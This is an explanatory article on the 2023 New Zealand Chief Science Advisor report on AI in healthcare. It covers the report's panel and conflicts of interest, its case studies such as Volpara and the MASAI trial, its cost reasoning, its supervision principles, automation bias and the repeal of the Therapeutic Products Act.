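# Capturing the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand: the 2023 Report of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor

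## How the report was commissioned, written and released

*Capturing the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* is a 153-page report on what artificial intelligence could do for New Zealand's health system and what the government would need to put in place first. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor wrote it at the request of Chris Hipkins, who was prime minister for most of 2023, and published it on 15 December that year. The office called it a "rapid report" and limited its recommendations to the next five years because it expected the technology to change quickly.

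New Zealand's prime ministers have had a chief science advisor since 2009. The advisor gives independent scientific advice to the prime minister and the government and, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), contributes to public debate on scientific issues. Juliet Gerrard, a biochemist at the University of Auckland, held the post from July 2018 to June 2024. She had chaired the council of the Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research, according to the Science Media Centre's *PM's New Chief Science Advisor*. Ian Town, chief science advisor at the Ministry of Health, co-chaired the AI project with her. He had led the technical group advising on COVID-19 vaccines. The other three authors, Rebecca Benson, Emma Brown and Carolle Varughese, were analysts in Gerrard's office. Their backgrounds were in social science, engineering and public policy, so the office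 depended on outsiders for most of its knowledge of AI.

New Zealand's health system was being reorganised when the report was written. In July 2022, Health New Zealand (Te Whatu Ora), the national agency that runs public hospitals and funds most public health services, had replaced 20 district health boards. The boards had used different record-keeping systems, which were hard to merge, and parts of the sector still worked on paper. People consulted for the report disagreed about how much of the national record was digital. The system was also short of staff. The report cites roughly 8,000 vacancies in July 2023, a 2022 survey in which 93% of doctors said there was "definitely" a workforce crisis, and a 2019 study in which one in three nurses planned to leave their roles within a year. The authors did not expect a large increase in the health budget. Much of their case for AI is that software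 might save staff some time when the system could not easily enlarge its workforce.

### The commission

Healthcare was to be the first topic in a series on AI. In its terms of reference, the office promised "an opportunities focus", while keeping in mind the challenges for the workforce and for medical ethics. It planned to scan expertise in New Zealand, covering businesses and consumers as well as researchers, and to produce a short report with recommendations for government before the 2023 election. It excluded from its scope the macroeconomic effects of AI, existential and civilisation-level threats, and the intersection of AI with mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge).

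The office's minutes, *Meeting 1* (2023), record that the expert panel agreed on 29 June to leave out mātauranga Māori until the outcome of Wai 262, a claim about control over Māori knowledge and native species. The claimants lodged it in 1991 with the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown. The Tribunal issued its final report in 2011, but the Crown had yet to complete its response in 2023, so in practice the panel left the question to others. Treaty obligations and control over Māori data stayed in scope. At the same meeting, the panel added consumers, particularly Māori consumers, to the sources of expertise that the office should canvass.

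The report defines AI as technologies that simulate the human ability to learn, reason, self-correct and create, and divides it into two kinds. Predictive AI learns to map inputs onto outputs from labelled examples, such as scans paired with diagnoses. It is fairly simple to test. Evaluators run the trained model on a set of cases and report the percentage of its answers that match an expert's judgement or, better, the patient's known clinical outcome. Generative AI learns patterns from large amounts of data and produces new text, images or sound in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, for example, learned by predicting the next word in its training texts. People use generative AI for open-ended tasks, and in 2023 there was no established way to score its performance on them. It also sometimes produces credible answers that are wrong. Because predictive AI is easier to test, the authors later ask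 for different kinds of assurance for each.

The report draws the boundary of AI loosely. It counts linear regression, a statistical technique much older than AI, among the methods a predictive system may use. Its first case study is a COVID-19 triage score that a team in Auckland built with logistic regression on 13 variables. The case study ends with the remark that the score did not use AI, although it fits the report's own definition. The report explains that its definition errs on the side of inclusion, which is reasonable for a report about adoption, since a simple score raises many of the same questions about privacy and clinicians' trust as a more complex system. The report leaves out artificial general intelligence, a term for systems that match or exceed people across most tasks.

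### The panel and its three meetings

Seven experts joined Gerrard and Town on the panel. Ali Knott, Michael Witbrock and Vithya Yogarajan were AI researchers at universities in Wellington and Auckland. James Maclaurin, a philosopher at the University of Otago, drafted the first set of principles. Karaitiana Taiuru, a consultant on Māori data and tikanga (customary practice), worked with him on the final set. Megan Tapsell came from the AI Forum, an industry association, and Robyn Whittaker from Health New Zealand and the University of Auckland.

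The second meeting, on 26 July, began with a video talk by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to the office's minutes, *AI – Panel meeting 2* (2023), the panel then discussed how to evaluate a tool with no fixed task and who is liable for it. Members wanted to judge AI against likely outcomes rather than ideal ones, a point that appears almost unchanged in the final report as principle 9, which compares AI with the care that people would actually receive. They also thought the draft dwelt too much on risk, and worried that the country might take no opportunities at all. Later that day, Ehsan Vaghefi of Toku Eyes, a company whose software reads retinal images, described trying to get a product into the New Zealand system.

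The third meeting, on 28 August, shows most clearly how the text took shape. The office's minutes, *AI – Panel meeting 3* (2023), cover a six-hour session with five presentations:

- Rosie Dobson presented research on what patients think about the use of their health data to develop AI. Many were comfortable with it on conditions: secure storage, removal of identifying details, a clinician involved in oversight, and data that stayed local and inside the health system. They were less comfortable with companies, and with universities too.
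- Enrico Coiera, who founded an Australian alliance for AI in healthcare, told the panel that there was no evaluation model for generative AI. Australia had a regulator, he said, but an under-resourced one that was poor at watching products once they were on the market.
- Thor Besier spoke about Formus Labs, a surgical-planning company that grew out of decades of publicly funded research. He thought New Zealand a good place to start such a firm, partly because its no-fault accident compensation scheme keeps injury claims out of court.
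- Three officials from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment called a national AI strategy "long overdue". They also described government attention to AI as strongly weighted towards risk.
- Leigh Donoghue argued that New Zealand could not win a salary war for doctors and nurses and should use AI to supplement them, starting with GPs' paperwork. By his comparison, the country was spending about as much on data and digital systems as England's National Health Service had in 2003.

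The panel then told the authors to add a section on consent, including "dynamic" consent (which patients can revise over time), and to cover federated learning, a way to train a model across several sites without pooling the data. It also asked for more nurses and pharmacists in the opening "vision", a short story about a GP named Jade in 2035. Most of these changes appear in the published report. The panel also wanted the principle on supervision to include a clause about procedures to minimise automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The published report discusses automation bias in its ethics chapter, but none of its 17 principles mentions it. There were only 12 principles in August, so the set changed considerably before publication.

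### Other evidence, and who had an interest

Beyond the panel, the authors consulted a reference group of about 130 people and organisations. They also spoke to clinicians, health administrators, AI entrepreneurs and policy makers, and reviewed the literature, citing more than 260 references. Their table of enablers and barriers in New Zealand draws on those conversations, and they warn that it mixes verifiable and subjective entries. That caution applies especially to companies' complaints about slow access to data and the health system, because the companies stood to gain from faster access.

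The reference group included people from several firms with products in the field. Among its members were Vaghefi, Besier, Remy Lim of Mercy Radiology, a private imaging practice in Auckland, and Pelu Tran of Ferrum Health, the American company that supplies Mercy with AI tools. Mercy and Ferrum appear in the same case study. The authors write that thanking contributors does not imply that those contributors endorse the project, and that some of the suggestions they received contradicted each other.

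Four panel members disclosed interests in footnotes. Knott was working on a commercial contract with Soul Machines, which makes talking digital avatars. Witbrock had small stockholdings in Volpara, a breast-imaging software company, and Fisher & Paykel Healthcare, a device maker. Tapsell sat on the board of Frontline Diagnostics. Whittaker chaired Health New Zealand's National AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group, which reviews proposals to use AI in public health services. McBeth (2023) reported in *AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group for Health* that the agency had convened the group by March 2023.

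The Volpara shareholding deserves the most attention because the panel picked Volpara for a large case study at the July meeting, which Witbrock attended. The company also supplied the report's cover image. The minutes don't record anyone declaring an interest or stepping aside. A small shareholding is weak evidence of bias, and the footnotes disclose it, but a case study chosen this way is better read as an illustration than as an independent assessment. Whittaker helped to shape advice about a review process that she ran, and she probably knew more about that process than anyone else on the panel.

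### Dates and structure

The panel had early drafts of the vision, principles and recommendations by 28 August 2023, and Gerrard and Town explain in the foreword that the office worked "at pace" to deliver draft recommendations before the election on 14 October. The cover sheet is marked "Delivered to the Government pre-election (October 2023)", but it dates the first version of the full report to 20 October, six days after the vote. The first version of the shorter *Key messages* edition (2023) is dated 30 October. The government probably received draft recommendations before the election and the complete text afterwards. Hipkins lost the election, and Christopher Luxon's coalition took office on 27 November. The office released the report on 15 December, leaving new ministers to act on a report their predecessors had requested.

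The report has 17 principles under six headings: Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown; safety and effectiveness; equity; control; evaluation and trust; and responsibility. The executive summary wrongly gives the number of headings as five. The 22 recommendations fall under eight themes, from mapping the country's needs to research funding. Each has steps for the first one to two years, and nearly all have more for years two to five. A column of considerations often suggests which agencies might do the work. The office had no power to assign tasks, so the report usually describes what agencies "could" do. The office did not rank the recommendations by importance.

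### Reception, and the end of the office

Press coverage appears to have been thin. In April 2024, Carolle Varughese (2024), in *AI in Healthcare report in the media* on the office's website, directed readers to one article, which was behind the *National Business Review* paywall. The trade outlet eHealthNews ran a column by Town (2024), *My View*, on 25 April. On 30 April its editor, Rebecca McBeth (2024), still called the report "new" in *Policies regulating use of AI in health needed*, more than four months after its release. A notice on the AI Forum's website, *Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor* (2024), gave a later release date, January 2024.

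That notice advertised the main public event, a symposium in Wellington on the afternoon of 11 April 2024, which followed a workshop for officials and experts. The symposium lasted an hour and forty minutes and was in-person only. According to the office, Town described how the panel had worked, and Di Sarfati, the head of the Ministry of Health, spoke about precision health. Donoghue, by then in charge of data and digital at Health New Zealand, said that some AI tools might be nearly ready for use but that the state of the health system's IT could delay others. A Soul Machines avatar called Dr Jade, which shares its name with the GP in the vision, summarised the report and took questions.

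Gerrard left on 30 June 2024, when her term ended as scheduled; NBR's *Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor Reappointed* (2021) gives the same date. Luxon did not replace her for almost a year. The public broadcaster RNZ reported that the office was "officially wound up" in October 2024, and that the *New Zealand Herald* had described an appointment that the government made and then abandoned. By December, according to RNZ's *Review of science sector, role of prime minister's chief science advisor* (2024), the office's website had been an archive for over a month and the decision on a successor was waiting for a review of the whole science system. The AI report had called for its principles to be revisited every year, or as often as the relevant authorities saw fit, but the team that wrote them had gone before the first anniversary of publication.

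In May 2025 Luxon appointed John Roche, the chief science advisor at the Ministry for Primary Industries, as the Prime Minister's chief science advisor (RNZ, *John Roche named as PM's new chief science advisor*, 2025). Roche also became deputy chair of a new science and technology council with a mandate of "focusing on economic benefits" (Science Media Centre, *New Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor and Council revealed*, 2025). He is a public servant, whereas Gerrard had come on secondment from a university, and DPMC described the post as part-time as of mid-2026. He told 1News that his advice was still independent, though "considerate of the drivers of the day", and that broad reports like those of his predecessors were "not part of the role as yet" (*PM's new chief science advisor on role changes*, 2025).

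## The AI tools the report examined

The report's 14 case studies range from Singapore's national health system to a home-help robot that a Year 12 student built for a school science fair. In the foreword, Gerrard and Town describe them as a glimpse of current and near-future capabilities, meant to start a conversation. The five covered here are a COVID-19 risk score, an ambulance dispatcher that existed only in simulation, and three uses of AI on medical images. The authors do not compare how patients fared with and without any of these five tools.

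### Deciding who gets help first

The report's first case is a score built to predict which people with COVID-19 would go to hospital or die. A team at the former Waitematā District Health Board in Auckland developed it using three district health boards' records from the Delta outbreak, and had it ready for Omicron. Community care hubs and GPs could then use it to decide which patients to attend to first.

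The method was logistic regression. It multiplies each of a patient's 13 variables by a weight learned from past cases and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a single number, z. A formula then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The team classed a risk of 0–9% as low, 10–19% as medium, and 20% or more as high. In an invented example, a patient with z = −1.5 has a predicted risk of 18%, which is medium. If another risk factor raises z to −1.0, the predicted risk becomes 27%, which is high. A risk of 20% corresponds to z of about −1.39, so a small difference between two patients can put them in different bands.

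The score was developed partly from records of hospital visits. People who struggle to get care appear less often in these records, and someone with an undiagnosed heart condition looks healthier in them than they are. To address this, the hubs also gave priority, separately from the score, to Māori and Pacific peoples, people in deprived areas, disabled people, and anyone not enrolled with a GP or similar provider. This was a sensible correction, but it didn't show how inaccurate the scores were for these groups.

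Clinicians disagreed about the tool. It appeared on the dashboard that community teams already used, with explanations and caveats, and it helped most when they had thousands of cases a day to sort. Some primary care clinicians preferred their own judgement. Both reactions are reasonable, since a GP may know things about a patient that the 13 variables leave out, while a hub sorting thousands of unfamiliar patients has little other information.

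The authors give no accuracy figures for the score, an important omission because the team built it on one variant and used it on another. If Omicron put a smaller share of infected people in hospital, the percentages would all have been too high, even if the score still ranked patients in the right order. The authors remark that the score did not use AI, but they kept the case partly because many people already understood it.

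Ambulance dispatchers must also set priorities, and each decision affects the next. Sending the nearest crew to a minor fall may leave nobody close to a cardiac arrest ten minutes later. Yi Mei and Jordan MacLachlan, computer scientists at Victoria University of Wellington, worked with colleagues to develop dispatch rules using genetic programming. This technique generates many candidate rules, tests each one in a simulation, and combines the best into new candidates over many rounds. The resulting rules cut simulated response times by up to 75% compared with a set designed by experts.

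That 75% is the best result, and the expert rules only approximate what human dispatchers do. A 75% reduction would turn a 12-minute response into a three-minute one, which no dispatch rule can achieve when the nearest free ambulance is ten minutes' drive away. The paper also cites a US government estimate that cutting average response times by one minute could save over 10,000 American lives a year, but this isn't evidence that the software would make ambulances faster. The researchers had a government grant and a partnership with Wellington Free Ambulance to develop a version for real use.

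### Reading medical images

*Capturing the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* presents computer vision, software that interprets images, as very promising. It says that computers are better than humans at recognising patterns, and that radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Its largest example is Volpara, the Wellington company in which one panel member held shares.

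Volpara's software measures breast density, the proportion of the breast that is fibrous and glandular tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram. Ralph Highnam, the company's founder, said that researchers had discussed density since the mid-1970s, but that judging it by eye was so subjective that the field fell into disrepute until software could measure it.

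The sample scorecard in the report gives a breast density of 24.4% and indicates that cancers would be very hard to see. Even a dense breast can have a percentage this low, because fat makes up most of the volume of many breasts. The software then enters the density into a standard risk model, Tyrer-Cuzick, along with other factors such as the patient's body mass index. The model estimates her lifetime risk of breast cancer at 23%. According to the report, this might qualify her for genetic testing or an MRI scan, and an American clinic might offer her an ultrasound.

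The evidence for Volpara's software is mostly about uptake. Clinics used it in over 40% of US breast cancer screenings, covering more than 15 million women a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2010. Both the FDA and the European Society of Breast Imaging recommend telling women their breast density. This shows that clinicians and regulators take the measurement seriously, but it doesn't establish that women who receive a scorecard live longer, or that the extra scans do more good than harm. A Danish study cited elsewhere in the report comes closer to showing a benefit. Its researchers modelled breast cancer risk from national data and found that inviting women by predicted risk, instead of by age alone, could detect more invasive cancers with the same number of screens. Lunit, a South Korean maker of cancer-detection software, bought Volpara in 2024.

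The report gives less evidence for THEIA, software that came out of the Auckland Bioengineering Institute. The company Toku Eyes uses it to check retinal images for diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye) and other conditions. A pharmacy, optician or GP could take the picture, which would spare rural patients a trip to a main centre. The report gives no error rates, and its only reference for the case is the company's website. It describes THEIA as registered as a medical device in New Zealand but also as "yet to be cleared for sale", without specifying in which country.

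Mercy Radiology, a private practice in Auckland, used three AI tools. One helped to identify fractures on X-rays, another removed noise from PET scans, and the third looked for lung nodules on CT scans. Remy Lim, the medical director, described a general sense among staff that the tools had made the practice more efficient, but nobody had formally assessed them. Staff impressions are weak evidence of efficiency, because software that marks possible fractures may speed up clear cases but slow down others while a radiologist rules out false alarms, and staff may not notice the overall effect. Mercy could have timed its readings and counted missed fractures before and after introducing the software. Its experience is more useful as evidence about adoption than about efficiency. A private clinic could choose tools from Ferrum Health's marketplace according to its needs and willingness to innovate,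 whereas a public hospital would probably face additional steps.

The report discussed one much stronger test, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening called MASAI. Only interim results were available in 2023, and the report called them promising but too early to support conclusions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) has since presented the final results.

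In the trial's standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. For about half of the 105,934 women, AI first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that screening with AI reduced the reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

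Detecting more cancers is not a benefit in itself, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The final paper therefore looks at interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Headlines correctly gave the reduction as 12%, but the difference was roughly 11 cancers between two groups of about 53,000 women each. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was no worse than the standard method, which is what the researchers had set out to test, but it did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

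Other results favoured AI more clearly. The medical reference service epocrates reports that standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers, that AI-supported reading caught a larger share, and that specificity (the proportion of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. The extra detection therefore did not raise the rate of false alarms. Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using AI-supported screening. That seems right for Sweden, but New Zealand would still need to check the software on its own population, since a Swedish trial can provide little evidence of its accuracy for Māori and Pacific women.

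### Administrative work and generative AI

The report calls the automation of some administrative tasks "low-hanging fruit". For example, AI could help schedule operations, which requires matching the rosters of several staff with a free room and specialised equipment. It could also send reminders so that fewer patients miss appointments, write routine messages in several languages, and draft clinical notes from a recording of the consultation. Software that drafts these notes, now known as an AI scribe, already existed in 2023 and later spread quickly. The report warned that using it risked breaching the Privacy Commissioner's guidance.

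Some of the examples concern whole hospitals. At Singapore's National University Hospital, a dashboard for the emergency department displays current capacity, predicts how many patients will arrive, and issues instructions such as moving patients to other departments. The report also includes a New Zealand data scientist's account of a local model that predicted emergency arrivals over three-hour periods. Such forecasts help only if managers can move staff or patients in response, and the report acknowledges that the health system would have to learn to use its staff more flexibly.

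The report gives no figure for hours saved, so its case for administrative tools rests more on plausibility than measurement. The label "administrative" also covers tasks with very different risks. A receptionist can easily correct a wrong appointment time, but an AI scribe that leaves an allergy out of the notes could injure someone. The report recommends that once evaluation has shown clear efficiency gains, automation should become the default unless there is a compelling reason against it. The effect of this recommendation depends on someone doing the evaluations, and Mercy had not evaluated its own tools.

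Generative AI could do some of the same work, but according to the report, no such system was yet "medical grade". The report does not define the phrase, but in context it seems to mean that a system has passed an accepted evaluation and satisfied a regulator. Health New Zealand's guidance at the time ruled out using generative AI for diagnostic information or for handling any patient information.

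The authors still thought that some systems would probably reach that standard, and they describe several uses:

- summarising a patient's scattered records before a specialist appointment
- suggesting possible diagnoses, including rare ones a doctor might overlook
- explaining a condition or a consent form in the patient's own language and at a suitable level
- helping hospital data scientists to build predictive tools in days instead of months

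The report's most vivid examples come from a 2023 book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, by Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane. In one, OpenAI's model GPT-4 identified a hormonal disorder in a newborn baby. In another, it invented details while writing medical notes, and a separate GPT-4 session then produced a sound critique of the notes. These anecdotes show that the model could do such things at least once, but not how often it would miss a diagnosis or how often the second session would overlook the first one's mistakes.

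The authors also ran a small experiment with GPT-4. They described a swollen ankle and asked what the injury might be and what to ask a doctor in New Zealand. GPT-4 listed sprain, strain and fracture, recommended rest, ice, compression and elevation, and advised seeing a professional, or calling the public advice line Healthline if a doctor was hard to reach. It also warned that it was not a medical professional, which the authors considered important. But this was an easy test of one common injury, and because the prompt already mentioned a doctor's visit, the test could not show whether GPT-4 would have recommended one unprompted.

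### Why the authors preferred return on investment to savings

The report cites three forecasts of what AI would save in healthcare: US$150 billion in 2026, 5–10% of American health spending each year, and US$289,643.83 per hospital per day for treatment in ten years' time. Its authors doubted that the studies behind such figures were sound enough, or similar enough to New Zealand's circumstances, to guide the country's decisions. They also found it hard to imagine a convincing estimate of total savings for a health system that would adopt tools one at a time.

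Evidence on individual tools was scarce too. Voets, Veltman and colleagues' *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2022) found 20 eligible studies over five years, whereas researchers published more than 120,000 papers describing a new AI tool in a single year. Wolff, Pauling and colleagues' *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2020) found enough information to use in only six of 66 candidate studies. Such studies often left out indirect costs, and some omitted part of the cost of buying and running the tool.

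The authors had a second objection, which would hold even with perfect data. A public health system exists to improve health, and a tool that does this well may cost more overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital tests 1,000 people and treats everyone it diagnoses at a cost of $20,000 each:

| | Old test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Cases found | 5 | 8 |
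| Cost of treatment | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $220,000 |

The AI test is 40% cheaper, yet total spending rises by $20,000 because the hospital has three more patients to treat. The test therefore fails if judged on savings alone. The report prefers to measure return on investment, which compares the full cost of a tool, including training, updates and maintenance, with all its benefits, including better health. If treatment gives each of the three extra patients one more year of healthy life, and the government values such a year at $40,000, the additional $20,000 produces health benefits valued at $120,000. The report adds that part of a return like this is an assigned value, not money added to the health budget. In the example, the hospital still has to find the $20,000. Earlier detection can also reduce spending if it replaces expensive late treatment with cheaper early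 treatment.

The same problem arises in screening for diabetic eye disease, THEIA's field. The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025) covers 18 economic studies of AI in this field, nearly as many as Voets and colleagues had found for the whole of medicine. One of them, an American model of screening in children, assumed that AI would catch 89.3% of cases, compared with 33% for an eye-care provider, and correctly clear 88.2% of healthy children, compared with 95%. On those assumptions, AI would find far more disease and send more than twice as many healthy children for follow-up, both of which create work for eye clinics. Each site would also pay $10,000 for the software, $3,000 to connect it to other systems and $10,000 for support.

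Return on investment is a better measure, but it is harder to calculate because it requires knowing what a tool does for patients. None of the five case studies gives enough information to calculate it, and the wider literature has not solved the problem either. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review that searched for studies up to April 2025, reports that most studies found savings or good value for money, but only 28% counted the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation.

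Bealing (2026), in *Benefits of AI for the health system*, estimated that AI could save New Zealand $15.5 billion to $31 billion over ten years. He wrote the assessment at the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research for Orchestral, a health-data company. He applied the American savings range of 5–10%, which the 2023 report had declined to rely on, to New Zealand's health spending. About 35% of the gains in the American estimate come from lower administrative costs, and American hospitals and insurers spend heavily on billing that a tax-funded system largely avoids. Bealing did not assess costs or return on investment, but suggested them as a natural next step. His estimate therefore covers only possible gross savings, and a hospital cannot use it to decide whether a particular tool is worth buying.

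## Rules for testing, supervising and regulating AI, and the response to them

Principle 10 would affect daily work in a clinic more than any of the other 16, because it determines when a person has to check what an AI system produces. Where staff supervise the AI, three conditions apply:

- (a) Someone must independently check all AI-generated information relevant to treatment before anyone acts on it.
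- (b) Supervisors must be competent to make the decisions they are asking the AI to make, so its task must fall within their scope of practice.
- (c) Everyone who uses AI in a clinical setting should have training in it, including when a given tool is likely to be more or less accurate and how to write prompts.

A health service may use AI unsupervised if the use meets one of two further conditions:

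- (d) The use is low-risk, and ongoing audit and evaluation show that it increases accuracy, equity or patient satisfaction, or that it lowers cost without sacrificing any of these.
- (e) The use is medium-risk, and ongoing audit shows that it is demonstrably "more accurate and/or unbiased" than the people it replaces.

The principle doesn't mention high-risk uses, though presumably they always need supervision. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor also didn't define the risk levels. The "and/or" in (e) is a weakness because, read literally, it would let a tool that is less biased than doctors but also less accurate operate unsupervised. Principle 15 sets a stricter test for a less dangerous situation. It allows the health system to require clinicians to use AI as a "co-pilot" only where audit shows that the AI is more accurate than people and no more biased.

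Several other principles cover testing and responsibility for AI. Under principle 5, every organisation that delivers care needs an AI policy that includes assessing tools before use and continuing to evaluate them afterwards. Principle 16 makes these organisations responsible for buying, authorising and auditing their tools. Principle 12 bases trust in generative AI, whose workings are hard to explain, on regular audits and on telling people the results. Principle 17 leaves practitioners liable for the AI they supervise and for any decision they make using its advice.

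Under principles 6 and 9, assessors should compare a tool with the alternatives available in New Zealand and with the care that people are actually likely to get. This can conflict with principle 10. Suppose, with invented figures, that an eye specialist detects 90% of cases of a disease, but only half of a rural district's patients see a specialist. The district then finds 45% of its cases. Software at the local GP clinic detects only 80%, but 90% of patients go there, so it would find 72%. Principle 9 favours the software. But the GP can't supervise it under (b) without being competent to read retinal images, and it can't run unsupervised under (e) if its accuracy is compared with the specialist's. The authors acknowledge that some principles create tensions, but they don't suggest how to resolve this one, which affects the tools most likely to widen access to care.

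### Applying the rules to an AI scribe

*Capturing the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* classes note-taking by AI scribes as administrative work, which suggests a low risk. But other clinicians prescribe from those notes, so the risk depends on what the notes contain. An appointment letter is low-risk, while a list of medicines is at least medium-risk and clearly counts as information relevant to treatment.

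The report does not define "independently", so a hospital could count any of three methods as an independent check. Normally the doctor who saw the patient reads the draft and corrects it, but reading the draft first can influence the doctor's own memory of the conversation, and omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page points to them. Replaying the recording would be a better check, but a slow one. Heidi Health, the Australian company whose scribe New Zealand's emergency departments now use, said that its trials cut the average time spent documenting patient notes from 17 minutes to 4, according to RNZ (2025). A doctor who also replayed a 15-minute consultation would spend 19 minutes, longer than without the scribe. A quicker option would be to write down the diagnosis, drugs, doses and allergies before opening the draft, then compare the two.

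The other supervision conditions are easier to meet. Any doctor is competent to write notes, and training can cover known weaknesses. Health NZ's staff guidance, *Generative AI and large language models*, warns that these systems have limited support for te reo Māori (the Māori language), which can lead to misunderstandings and inaccuracies. To run a scribe unsupervised on medium-risk notes, a hospital would need evidence that the scribe's notes were more accurate or less biased than doctors' own. Under principle 9, the fair comparison is with the notes a tired doctor writes at the end of a shift.

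Principle 17 would make a doctor who relies on an AI-written note liable for a decision based on it. That is reasonable for a wrong dose the doctor could have noticed, but less reasonable if the software mishandles a particular accent, since each doctor would see only a few of the errors and only a hospital-wide audit would reveal the pattern. Under the country's no-fault compensation scheme, the doctor is more likely to face a complaint or professional discipline than a lawsuit. Principle 17 also covers only practitioners who supervise AI, and no principle states who is liable when an unsupervised system injures a patient. Recommendation 8 is for a liability framework that distinguishes between uses, levels of supervision and levels of risk, so principle 17 was evidently not meant to settle the question of liability.

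### Automation bias

All of this works only if the person checking the draft keeps paying attention. Automation bias often sets in because people become less vigilant as they get used to a system. The report's ethics chapter calls this a "real danger" with generative AI, because students and qualified staff alike may come to rely on tools that are good enough most of the time.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error and a doctor signs ten notes a shift. The doctor will see about one bad draft every five shifts, among dozens of sound ones. If doctors catch 70% of the errors, each will miss one roughly every 17 shifts. That may seem tolerable, but 1,250 doctors working one shift each would sign about 75 notes with serious errors.

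In August 2023, the panel asked for a clause in draft principle 6(a), which the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor minuted as "with procedures put in place to minimize automation bias". The published principle 10(a), apparently the successor to 6(a), includes only the independent check. Condition (c) helps somewhat, since staff who know where a tool tends to fail can check those cases more carefully. But training does not guarantee that they will keep doing so, and the missing clause would have made this the organisation's responsibility as well as the doctor's.

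The ethics chapter suggests that the health system consider measures against automation bias similar to those in aviation, which has long dealt with the problem and deliberately addresses it in pilots' continuing certification. A hospital could, for example, plant errors in practice notes during training and record how many its doctors catch. This would also help measure whether supervision works. The report calls supervision essential but doesn't explain how to test it.

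### The checklist and the recommendations

Health New Zealand already had a way of assessing AI tools before use. Its AI advisory group asked developers to answer questions under 12 headings, which the report reprints. Developers had to describe the problem and why AI suited it, their team, the algorithm and its training data, and how they had involved patients and Māori. Other questions covered testing, bias, the tool's place in clinical work, staff training and later monitoring. Developers also had to say whether they planned human oversight, who would be accountable and whether they would retrain the AI.

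These are sensible questions, and they cover most of what principle 5 requires. But they have no pass marks, so the outcome depends on the group's judgement. By contrast, the Translational Evaluation of Healthcare AI framework, which the report also describes, lets assessors score and weight a tool's capability, usefulness and adoption. The checklist still asked about developers' relationship with Waitematā District Health Board, which no longer existed. In 2023 the agency was still developing a separate checklist for reviewing tools already in use. The group's remit covered national health services, which left private clinics to make their own arrangements.

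Recommendation 2 is to review existing law and policy, then create a framework that distinguishes between types of AI and ensures independent testing. Regulation should limit the adoption of a tool until there is an established, good way to evaluate it. Under Recommendation 8, agencies would adopt principles, evaluate tools before and after introduction, and check that the system can cope with the results, such as a rise in detected cancers. Experimental use of unproven tools would not be allowed outside authorised clinical settings. According to the report, there was no established method for evaluating generative AI. Read strictly, both recommendations would therefore have restricted AI scribes in 2023.

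Much of the rest is preparatory. Ten of the 22 recommendations begin by asking someone to assess, identify or understand something, and 19 include at least one step of mapping, monitoring or evaluation. The exceptions are numbers 15, 18 and 22, on Māori data sovereignty, data access and networks. (This count follows the PDF. The web page, the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *Recommendations*, repeats the text of number 3 under number 5 and that of number 6 under number 7.) None of the 22 has a budget, a calendar deadline or a firm owner. Recommendation 2 comes closest to naming one, with a framework that the Ministry of Health "could" lead. Some mapping was reasonable for an advisory office, but it left ministers little they could simply approve.

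### The law the report relied on

The authors expected much of the regulation to come from the Therapeutic Products Act 2023. According to the Ministry of Health, the Act received royal assent on 26 July 2023, and all its provisions had to take effect by 1 September 2026. A new regulator could then have required authorisation for software with a therapeutic purpose, such as a program that diagnoses disease from scans. The authors acknowledged that the criteria for authorisation did not yet exist and that the Act would not cover every use of AI or its ethics. Even so, six recommendations refer to the Act or its regulator, and the liability framework in recommendation 8 depends on product standards that the regulator was to set.

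The regulator never came into being. The law firm Dentons, in *New bill to repeal Therapeutic Products Act 2023 introduced*, describes the repeal as consistent with the coalition's election promises, so the new government was already committed to abolishing the Therapeutic Products Act when the office published its report. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, argued that the Act would have overregulated low-risk products, imposed unnecessary costs and made medicines and medical products harder to get. Parliament passed the repeal in mid-December 2024, and the Governor-General signed it on 17 December, according to *New Zealand Regulatory Update*, a notice from the commercial supplier FxMed.

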